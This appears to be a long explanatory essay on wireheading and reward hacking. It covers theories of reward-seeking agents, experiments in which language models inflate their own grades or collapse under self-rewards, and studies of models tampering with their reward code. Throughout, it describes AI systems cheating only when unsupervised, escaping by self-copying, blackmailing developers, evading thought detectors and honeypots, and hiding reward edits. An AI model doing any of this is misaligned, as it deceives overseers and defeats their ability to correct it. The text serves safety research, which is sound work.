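| Second sale | Earn money | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| A sale after many others | Earn money | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A sale after the AGI learns how its reward is stored | Both | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The AGI edits the number | Raise the number | 0 | 100 | 8 | 50 |

In the fourth row, the AGI knows exactly how its reward works, but this knowledge doesn't change what it values. "Earn money" already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no prediction error and the new concept gets no credit. Psychologists call this effect blocking when they see it in animals. The AGI starts to value such an edit only after making one.

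### Weak and strong drives to wirehead

An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong drive would do anything to get it. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have the weak drive by default, since it will probably form a concept of its own reward, or of feeling good, and some credit for rewards will go to that concept. The weak drive would be difficult to remove, but Byrnes thinks the strong one is easy to avoid, because the agent will care about something else as long as credit has gone to anything else at least once.

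That sets a very low bar. After the last row of the table, the AGI still values money at 8, much as people with severe addictions often still love their families, so it doesn't strictly have a strong drive. But it values the edit at 50 and will choose it over money whenever the two conflict.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the agent first gets access to its reward channel. The thread predicts that a "baby" AGI with easy access will try the channel, get an enormous reward and do little else from then on. An "adult" AGI already has goals and uses them to judge the plan of editing its reward. It can foresee that the edit would make it stop earning money, which counts against the plan. The thread says an adult would "maybe, maybe not" wirehead, because it could still edit its reward by mistake or out of curiosity, and one experience might be enough.

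Byrnes compares this with cocaine. Reading about how the drug affects the brain doesn't make anyone an addict, because the assessors learn very little from second-hand information, though they learn a lot from a first dose.

This protection works only if the assessors are somewhat wrong. If they predicted reward perfectly for every plan, including plans the agent had never tried, they would immediately give the edit a value of 100. But if they learned too little, the designers could not use the reward function to teach the agent what they wanted. Byrnes calls this a catch-22. The agent might also interfere with further learning to protect the values it has, much as Omohundro's chess machine would protect its goal.

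A wireheading AGI could be harmless if a flood of reward disrupts its thinking, as it seems to in people. But an AGI that considers wireheading while its mind is still clear will realise that people would probably switch it off and repair it. Like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, it then has a reason to secure its power supply and its building before it wireheads.

### A mathematician and a pill

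In a forum exchange with Byrnes, a commenter suggested that a mathematician who had spent years trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having proved it. But if the mathematician's brain learns from reward, why would the mathematician turn the reward down?

Byrnes replied that the desire to prove the hypothesis is not a built-in drive. It probably comes from curiosity, which a person satisfies by working something out, and the wish to feel liked or admired, which are both built in. Byrnes then predicted how mathematicians would respond to several offers.

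| Offer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The experience of working out something important and being admired for it, though not for the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, on the assumption that it means solving some other problem |
| A false memory of having solved the hypothesis | No |
| The good feeling alone, as from cocaine | No |
| The solution, told in secret, with full public credit | Yes, from at least some people |

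The false memory would leave the mathematician as satisfied as someone with a real proof, so it separates wanting a result from wanting the feeling of it. A mathematician who wanted only the feeling should take the pill, because it is much quicker than doing the mathematics. One who wants the proof will refuse, because the plan, at the moment of choosing, includes the thought "and I won't have solved it".

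Byrnes instead says the mathematician refuses because the false memory would provide neither understanding nor admiration. That reason seems weaker, since a good enough false memory could include both. The refusal makes more sense if the mathematician's brain has attached value to the proof itself and judges the offer by that value.

The opposite test would be to offer the mathematician a real proof, which they would write down and then completely forget. Someone who wants the result should accept, even though no feeling will last. Some people have a different wish, to find the answer themselves, and the proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, which AI helped to find, doesn't satisfy it, though it does satisfy people who wanted an answer.

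The commenter doubted that learning from reward could explain the refusal, and suspected that evolution was mostly responsible. In the commenter's example, a simple agent that gets reward when somebody presses a button might enjoy videos of the button. A slightly cleverer agent would care about the real button, and an even cleverer one would notice the wire behind it that leads to its reward circuit. Designers would have to stop this progress at exactly the right place. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning will lose interest in the videos, because no reward follows them. It could also understand the wire and not want to touch it, since cutting into the wall would destroy the thing it values.

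Even if Byrnes is right, this agent is not safe. It wants people to press the button, so it may seize the button or force them to press it. It has avoided wireheading in the narrow sense of rewiring itself, but it is still hacking its reward.

### Rewards that depend only on outward behaviour

Byrnes was most interested in the mathematicians who would turn down secret help. Accepting it would win them admiration, but they would know they hadn't earned it. Byrnes thinks that human social rewards depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what happens to them, and that most artificial reward functions leave this out.

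Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's outwardly visible actions and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a reward model that rates a language model's answers. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on something about the agent's thoughts. Curiosity rewards do this in a limited way, though Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AGI harder to align.

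Suppose one robot returns a lost wallet because it wants the owner to have it back, and another because it has noticed a security camera. A behaviorist reward function has to give both the same reward. A reward function that also had access to the robots' plans could reward only the first.

In Byrnes's model, the assessors would supply this access. The built-in reward system can't interpret a thought about tax law, but an assessor can send it an estimate of how likely the thought is to lead to eating, or to breaking a promise. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it provides only a few fixed measures of the thought, not an explanation of it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes Byrnes's work on using human social and moral drives as a possible starting point for designing such rewards.

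### Why behaviorist rewards might produce schemers

Byrnes says an AI is scheming if it acts cooperative while looking for a chance to do something terrible, such as copying itself onto the internet and gathering money and power there, even if the chance never comes. Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce such AIs if reinforcement learning is powerful enough, because a penalty for stealing is, in practice, also a penalty for getting caught stealing.

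To illustrate the incentive, suppose an AI earns 5 points for doing a task honestly and 10 for cheating undetected, but loses 20 if its supervisor catches it cheating. The supervisor inspects 90% of tasks and always catches cheating on those.

| Policy | Average reward per task |
|---|---:|
| Always cheat | −17 |
| Never cheat | 5 |
| Cheat only when the supervisor won't inspect | 5.5 |

If the supervisor inspects 99% of tasks, the third policy still earns 5.05 points, compared with 5 for honesty. Better supervision shrinks this advantage, but some remains until inspection is perfect or the AI can no longer predict inspections. However, training might not find an advantage as small as 0.05 points.

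The general argument is that an escaped copy would be useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to write excellent scientific papers could use the copy to run experiments and hire ghostwriters, while one that wants to wirehead could use it to blackmail the laboratory into setting its reward to the maximum. Byrnes accepts that the argument is not conclusive, because training often misses strategies that would earn more reward.

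Designers might try to train the desire away with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes replies that a prisoner still wants to leave after guards have caught and punished him several times. If a riot left the gate open, he would go. He has learned which escapes fail, and an AI punished for taking honeypots would likewise get better at telling real opportunities from fake ones.

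The comparison assumes that the AI, like the prisoner, wants to get past its guards from the start, but an AI has no such desire until training gives it one. Honeypots could therefore work better if designers used them before undetected cheating had earned the AI much reward. Byrnes would answer that an AI can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and that supervisors will miss some of the early cases.

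An AGI could surely learn the rule "don't cheat" with an exception for unsupervised tasks, though the rule might be easier to learn without one. Game-playing programs already learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. Byrnes grants that AI assistants that help with supervision might stop an AI from acting on its wishes, but doubts that they would catch enough to change the wishes themselves.

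Critics of the argument pointed out that language models trained on human feedback had not tried to take over countries. Byrnes argues that this is because such training adds little to what the models can do, since most of their abilities come from predicting text. The argument applies to systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, and will apply to future language models only if they do too.

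### What a reward for thoughts would invite

Byrnes admits that the 2025 essay doesn't explain in detail how the argument would fail for rewards based on an agent's thoughts. Such a reward can penalize a plan to cheat unseen, because the plan is visible in the agent's thoughts. But it also gives the agent a reason to change how its thoughts look.

The same model explains why. The part of the system that produces thoughts searches for ones that score well, and because the assessors are imperfect, it will also find thoughts that exploit their mistakes. Byrnes can't cry at will, but can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. The assessor that controls crying responds to the imagined kittens although nothing sad has happened.

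An AGI rewarded for kind intentions could similarly collect reward by imagining generous acts without ever performing any. Designers could require the thought to lead to an action, but the AGI might still describe a harmful action in flattering terms, as people readily do when they call their own stubbornness firmness. If an assessor penalises thoughts of theft, the thought "I'm borrowing this until they need it" may escape the penalty, although the owner still loses the property.

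A penalty for deceptive thoughts could encourage self-deception. Suppose an AGI loses 10 points whenever a detector finds the thought "this claim is false, but I'll make it anyway". The AGI can avoid the penalty by making only claims it believes, or by not checking a convenient claim, so that it never learns the claim is false. The detector finds no deceptive thought in either case. The second strategy resembles that of the cleaning robot that rewrites its beliefs about the floor, except that the AGI only has to skip a check.

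The AGI's thoughts might also change form while its plan stays the same. A detector learns to recognise deception from examples of how the AGI represents it. If training penalises whatever the detector finds, training favours representations that the detector misses and that lead to the same rewarded action. The AGI needn't intend to hide anything, just as Eurisko's H59 didn't intend to cheat.

Designers could avoid putting this pressure on the detector by using it only for monitoring, not for reward. The detector would then stay more accurate, but it would no longer train the AGI to have better intentions, which was the reason for rewarding thoughts. Some of the pressure also returns if engineers discard every version of the AGI that sets off the detector, because they are then selecting for versions that don't set it off.

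Brains limit the problem by giving people little direct control over their assessors. Minsky feared that a mind might gain such control and trigger the pleasure of success at will. People can still influence their feelings indirectly, and Byrnes notes that an AGI might have more control because it may be able to edit its assessors as software.

### Turner's argument that learners won't aim for reward

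All this assumes that the agent does whatever earns reward, which is not the same as wanting reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents that mainly want reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, shows how much readers disagreed over which algorithms the argument covers.

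In Turner's account, reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, pick it up". It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot wasn't thinking about it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, which is a bad result by its present values.

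Turner argues that training also selects for anything that reliably goes with reward, in answer to the common reply that selecting for agents that get high reward should produce agents that want it. If the goal in a game is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red things. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people don't make that their aim in life.

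Turner also argues that theorems proving a learner ends up with the best possible policy don't apply to the real world, because they typically require the learner to keep trying every action. A person who learned that way would eventually have to try every drug, and a robot would soon destroy itself.

Turner says his argument is mainly about algorithms such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the world, and doesn't cover AIXI. He also allows that agents may want reward a little, as many people want pleasure. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, including ones that plan. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because an algorithm can be designed to increase reward while the policy it produces pursues something else.

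Turner later withdrew one of the supporting arguments, which was that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen thoughts about reward. But language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a thought such as "this will get a high score". In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022 but keeps the main claim. The essay argues that finding an unintended way to do well on a task is not evidence of trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake.

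### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that advanced agents will

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes can't tell a message about the goal from the thing the message is about.

Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a perfectly accurate number, from 0 to 1, for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as reward. The AI can explain its past rewards in two ways:

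- Its reward is the number on the box.
- Its reward is the number the camera sees.

The designers want the AI to believe the first explanation, but both explanations fit the past data equally well. The AI can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward goes to 1 while the box still shows 0.7, so the first explanation is wrong. From then on, the AI's best plan for getting reward is to control what the camera sees.

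Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how many steps the AI has left. Suppose ordinary work brings a reward of 0.7 per step, the test takes one step with no reward, and a covered camera brings 1 per step if the second explanation is right. With 1,000 steps left, the test raises the AI's expected reward if the AI gives the second explanation a probability above about 0.23%. With five steps left, the probability must be above 58%.

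The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and recognises the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
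6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, who try to stop it.

The third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, so the program would never test the more complex theory. But an AI that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already has most of what it needs to form such a theory.

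Designers could add a button that tells the AI to ignore certain rewards, such as those from the piece of paper. But the AI could then adopt the explanation "my reward is what the camera sees when nobody presses the button", which fits just as well. Cohen suggests that enough complications like this might make the unwanted explanation too complex for the AI to consider, and wants researchers to test this.

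If all six assumptions hold, the agent keeps going after it covers the camera, because it can always make its future reward a little more certain by using more energy to defend the camera. People need some of that energy to grow food. The researchers wrote in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this type.

Cohen's preferred remedy is to have AI imitate people, since no person has ever taken over the world. Another is an agent that maximizes only the reward it gets during a short session in a sealed room with its human operator. It might manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for anything after the door opens. A third agent assumes the worst outcome that any plausible hypothesis predicts, and asks a human mentor to act whenever all its options look bad. All three designs limit the AI's abilities to make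 it safer.

### Where the two sides part

In the interview, Cohen answers Turner's argument with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent must work out what earns points in each game, so it has to treat the score as evidence about its goal. It can then also consider whether its goal is the score itself. Cohen doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. Cohen also considers evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and can't practise on imagined situations. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people respond to them, but a training program with a good model of the world could simulate them in advance.

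Turner's robot has no reason to use the piece of paper, because it already wants rubbish in bins and no camera reading could show that it should want something else. Turner's conclusion therefore depends on the agent forming firm goals about the world before it thinks much about reward, and keeping them when it does, whereas Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends on the agent staying uncertain about its goal and treating reward as evidence of what the goal is.

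Both kinds of agent are possible, and designers may have reasons to want the second. An agent open to correction has to treat some signal from people as evidence that its goal is wrong, and it could then try to control that signal. Turner's robot isn't tempted to do this, but if training gave it the wrong goal, it has no reason to accept a better one.

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model, which puts both possibilities into one framework. In this model, training favours motivations that lead to behaviour that causes those motivations to be kept. Several very different motivations can do this. An agent might want reward itself. It might be a schemer that wants power later and gets high reward now so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have a mix of motives that together happen to produce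 high reward.

Suppose one delivery robot wants reward, another wants to run the depot some day, and a third only wants parcels to arrive. If reward always follows a delivery, all three behave the same, and training doesn't favor any of them. The motivation a robot ends up with then depends on which was easiest for it to acquire.

Suppose the forgotten test button is within reach during training, and pressing it earns more reward than a delivery. The first robot presses it for the reward, and the second presses it to keep its place. The third goes on delivering parcels and earns less, so training changes it. It may come to want reward, or it may only pick up a habit of pressing that button and still want to deliver parcels everywhere else. It would behave the same at the depot either way. To find out which has happened, the designers would have to offer it a new way to get reward without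 a delivery, preferably one that it doesn't recognise as a test.

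## Language models rewarded by their own grades

A language model that grades its own answers is much like the delivery robot beside the test button, because it can give itself a high grade whatever it has done. Developers still let models judge their own work, mainly because outside grading is expensive. Somebody has to work out solutions before a program can mark mathematics, and write tests before it can mark code. Some tasks, such as summarising an article, have no answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that people will find it harder to supply reliable answers as models reach or pass expert level.

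Self-grading can also be useful, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but only seconds to check that 89 and 97 do. A model could therefore catch mistakes when grading an answer that it couldn't avoid when writing it.

### When the grade becomes the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary.

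| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between their grades comes from the link to reward. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the model wrote an answer and then, if the condition required it, a grade. The training algorithm made the whole output more likely if the reward was above its recent average.

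In summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when training ignored the grade, so using the grade as the reward accounts for roughly 0.37. Some of the other 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because a good summary gets a low ROUGE score if it uses different words from the reference.

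Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. When training ignored the grade, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

The summaries may have gotten worse because the training method reinforces the answer and the grade together, so a bad summary with a grade of 1 gets as much reinforcement as a good one with the same grade. Africa and Ting did not test this explanation. The result also does not show that the models planned to cheat. As with Eurisko's H59, it could occur simply because high grades appeared and the system kept whatever scored well.

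Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition, a correct sum earns more reward only if the model grades it higher than a wrong one. Mistral may have been able to add single digits before training, and the reward gave it no incentive to stop answering correctly.

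### Why claiming full marks wins

Africa and Ting also prove that, under three assumptions, an ideal planner will always claim full marks. Let r be the highest average reward that an honest step can earn, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let γ be the discount factor. Claiming full marks at every step is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Doing one honest step first, and claiming full marks ever after, is worth at most

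r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r. For example, if r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the first plan is worth 10 and the second at most 9.8. A model that is honest at every step gets at most 8.

The first assumption is that claiming full marks always earns a reward of 1, which is true by design in the Selfgrade condition. The second is that honest work always earns less than 1. This is false for a model that gets every sum right, because it can honestly give itself full marks and gains nothing by faking. A model whose summary deserves 0.20 gains 0.80 by faking, which is consistent with the finding that inflation was worst in summarisation.

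The third assumption, that the model can always claim full marks, matters most in practice. Suppose an outside examiner has a 5% chance of catching a false claim at each step, and a model that is caught never receives reward again. With γ = 0.9, always faking is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, which is less than the 8 for honest work. If the chance is only 2%, faking is worth about 8.5, which is more than honest work. So occasional checks might be enough to deter a planner that values future reward.

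Africa and Ting's models would not have responded to that threat, because their training used only each round's own reward to score that round. A 5% chance of being caught would deter them only if the penalty came in the same round and brought the reward below −3. The examiner also needs to know what grades the answers deserve, which brings back some of the work of outside grading.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the proof shows that the model will give itself false grades, but not whether its work will get worse. The proof compares claiming full marks with doing the task, but a self-grading model can do both. It earns the same reward for a good summary with a grade of 1 as for a page of nonsense with a grade of 1.

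### Confidence as a reward

A model can reward itself without writing down a grade. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses the model's confidence as the only reward. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, and averages the result over the answer. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split would score 0, a 90–10 split about 0.51 and a 99–1 split about 1.61.

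Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards and tested it on new mathematics and on programming.

| Reward during training | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Match with the answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Match with the model's most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
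| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding a model for its confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding it for matching the answer key in mathematics, and much better in programming, perhaps because confidence rewards the whole chain of reasoning and not just the final answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved even more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in the test's chat format, so it had to learn to answer at all.

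Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that early gains from confidence rewards came mainly from following instructions better, and that reasoning improved only a little. For most of their models, accuracy peaked within about 20 training steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little even at first.

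The way a developer measures a model's confidence affects how the reward fails. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was the probability of the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and fifty score 0.005, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two rewards that averaged uncertainty over the answer led the model to repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The rewards based on Intuitor's measure and on agreement among answers worked the longest.

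### Agreement as a reward

If a model solves a problem several times and keeps getting the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question. The most common answer becomes the label, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

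Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that even when the label is wrong, a wrong answer correctly earns 0 as long as it differs from the label. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten solutions give 7 three times, 12 once and six other numbers once each. The most common answer, 7, becomes the label, and the six scattered answers correctly earn 0. So 60% of the rewards are right, but the only answer rewarded is wrong. The 92% figure therefore overstates the quality of the training signal.

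Training can also increase the lead of a wrong answer. Suppose each round doubles the odds of the leading answer. Its share of the vote grows from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84%, whether or not it is right. He et al. prove that if the same answer stays in the lead throughout training, the model will end up giving it every time. When they used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its main answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

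The majority vote can still improve, because training on one problem affects the model's answers to others. In He and colleagues' tests, training on single problems that the model kept getting wrong taught it to solve two problems it had not trained on. In one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, the trained model's average answer beat the original model's majority vote by more than 20 percentage points, which it couldn't have done by copying that vote.

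*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method for longer. On two sets of training problems, rewarding agreement did about as well as rewarding correct answers. On a third, harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

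Giving the same answer every time earns full reward, because identical answers always agree. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would similarly choose to watch a blank screen. The collapse came after about 1,000 steps, even though He et al. had tuned their settings to make training as stable as they could.

### What delays the collapse

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on several different tests, so answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to show when to stop. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, and the model kept improving through three passes. They could identify those problems without an answer key by choosing the ones where the model's answers agreed most with each other.

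Another of their remedies was to take the labels from the original model's votes and never update them, which kept training stable with about the same accuracy. Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when the reward was the model's confidence in its answers. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add an extra, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its score while its accuracy fell. Scoring with the current model prevented this.

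The two results are compatible because a frozen scorer's grade depends on what the model writes and a frozen label doesn't. The model can therefore write answers that the scorer grades too highly. A frozen label may be wrong, but training won't make it more wrong.

Training on few problems also helps prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Sets of 32 or 128 problems did not lead to collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. With few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each one without changing much else. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, its accuracy on other tests improved. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) treats collapse as a joint effect of many problems that share the same model settings, and derives a threshold for the size of the set. Test-time training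 on a short exam is therefore fairly safe, but a model can't be trained on everything this way.

Other safeguards try to spot or correct bad votes:

- *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks each problem separately, recording how large a share the leading answer has and how often the lead has recently changed. Neither figure requires an answer key.
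- *Co-rewarding* (2025) brings in rephrased versions of the questions, and separates the reward from the model's current policy. Rephrasing alone would not stop a model that gives the same answer to everything.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks solutions with outside tools, so that a popular wrong answer can lose its lead.

The third brings in evidence from outside the model, which the other two lack.

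### A model as its own judge

A model can also read its finished answer and decide whether to accept it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each question in a set of school mathematics questions and judge them without an answer key. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

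The wrong answers had become more convincing to other models as well as to the one that wrote them. A panel of three models from different companies accepted 55% of them in one run and an average of 65% over three runs, even though all three models had to agree. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once.

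The room for this kind of inflation depends on how often the model is wrong:

share accepted = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

The share of its own answers that a model accepts can therefore exceed its accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be as large as 80 points, and Zhou measured about 74. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at about 84% accuracy and the gap was 9 points. Self-judging is thus least trustworthy on problems that are hard for the model, where it would be most useful to developers.

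Zhou found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the one in front of it. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. In another test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the answer, and its verdict served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

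Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B got 93% of these questions right when it could reason, which the judge was allowed to do and the model in training was not. In a programming test, committing to an answer first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that either match or don't, so it can't yet be used for summaries, where Africa and Ting found the most inflation. It kept grades from being inflated, but accuracy hardly changed.

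Models did learn from judging themselves on a puzzle where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether their answer was correct. At around 200 training steps, the model began to exploit its own judge and the judgments became less accurate. Their accuracy later recovered, and the model kept improving. The score of a Qwen3-1.7B version tuned to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

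### Taking the grade out of the reward

In Africa and Ting's Honest condition, a model gains nothing by writing a false grade, so training no longer pushes grades up. But the reward must then come from somewhere else, and in that condition it comes from an outside score for every answer, which developers had hoped to avoid needing. Decoupled approval, which scores a different action from the one the agent takes, also needs a supervisor outside the model, and any outside test works only if the model can't alter it.

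Separation also doesn't correct existing overconfidence. Developers could correct it by rewarding the model for accurate grades, at least on a sample of answers that somebody has marked. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, and its penalty is the square of the difference between its grade and the true mark, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it always gives itself 1, its average penalty is 0.4. If it gives 0.6, its real chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24, the lowest possible.

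A model's grade of its own work can affect its training even when the grade isn't the reward. *S3Gym* (2026) tests whether language models can improve by judging their own moves in various environments. The model's scores help determine which experiences go into its later training data. The scores were only partly reliable, and were worse when success depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy. More accurate scoring did not by itself lead to more improvement.

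This kind of selection can bring grade inflation back. If developers keep only answers with a grade of at least 0.9, they will keep good answers from a strict grader along with poor answers from a generous one. If the training text includes the grades, the next model will also learn to grade generously, even though developers never rewarded a model for the grades it gave.

Africa and Ting also raise the possibility that a model could inflate its grades on purpose, because it understands that people use them to decide whether to trust or deploy it. Their experiment couldn't detect this because the grades in the Honest condition had no such consequences and the models were small. Researchers could test for it by telling a model in some trials that its grades will decide whether it is deployed, and in others that nobody will read them, then comparing both sets of grades with independent marks.

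## Language models that tamper with their tests and rewards

A language model that grades its own work can give itself full marks. If a separate program does the grading, the model can't do this, but it may still be able to change the program or the information the program reads. Researchers have found models doing both. They have also found models that leave the grader alone but pass the test without doing the task.

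### From flattery to editing the reward

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In the first task, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished.

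The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward, a setting it had never been trained in. The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials and took steps to hide the edit in seven of those. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

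Simple learners have to press a forgotten test button by accident before training can strengthen the habit. But this model had earned reward for flattery and for falsifying a checklist, and it generalized from these to tampering with its reward function, which had never earned it any reward.

The researchers also tried to remove the tampering with further training. Retraining a model not to flatter users made it tamper much less often, but didn't stop it entirely. Adding general training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference. So a developer who removed the flattery might think the problem was solved while some of the tampering remained.

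The set-up made tampering more likely than usual. The tasks rewarded dishonesty, the researchers told the model it was in training, and it had a private scratchpad for planning. Anthropic makes no claim about how often models in everyday use would tamper.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that used more realistic training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat its reward system, then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* adds that these environments came from the development of Claude. The model learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed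 it to do these things.

Because of the hints, the study doesn't show how often a model would find such shortcuts unaided. It does show that a model that learns to cheat on ordinary programming tasks can also begin to misbehave in more serious ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar effect in research published in August 2026.

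Training on human feedback, the usual way to make a model behave well, only partly worked. In notes on the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, chrisg777 explains that this training left the model misaligned in some contexts but not others. This could mislead a developer. If the safety training and the safety tests both consist mostly of conversations, the model may pass the tests and still sabotage a programming project.

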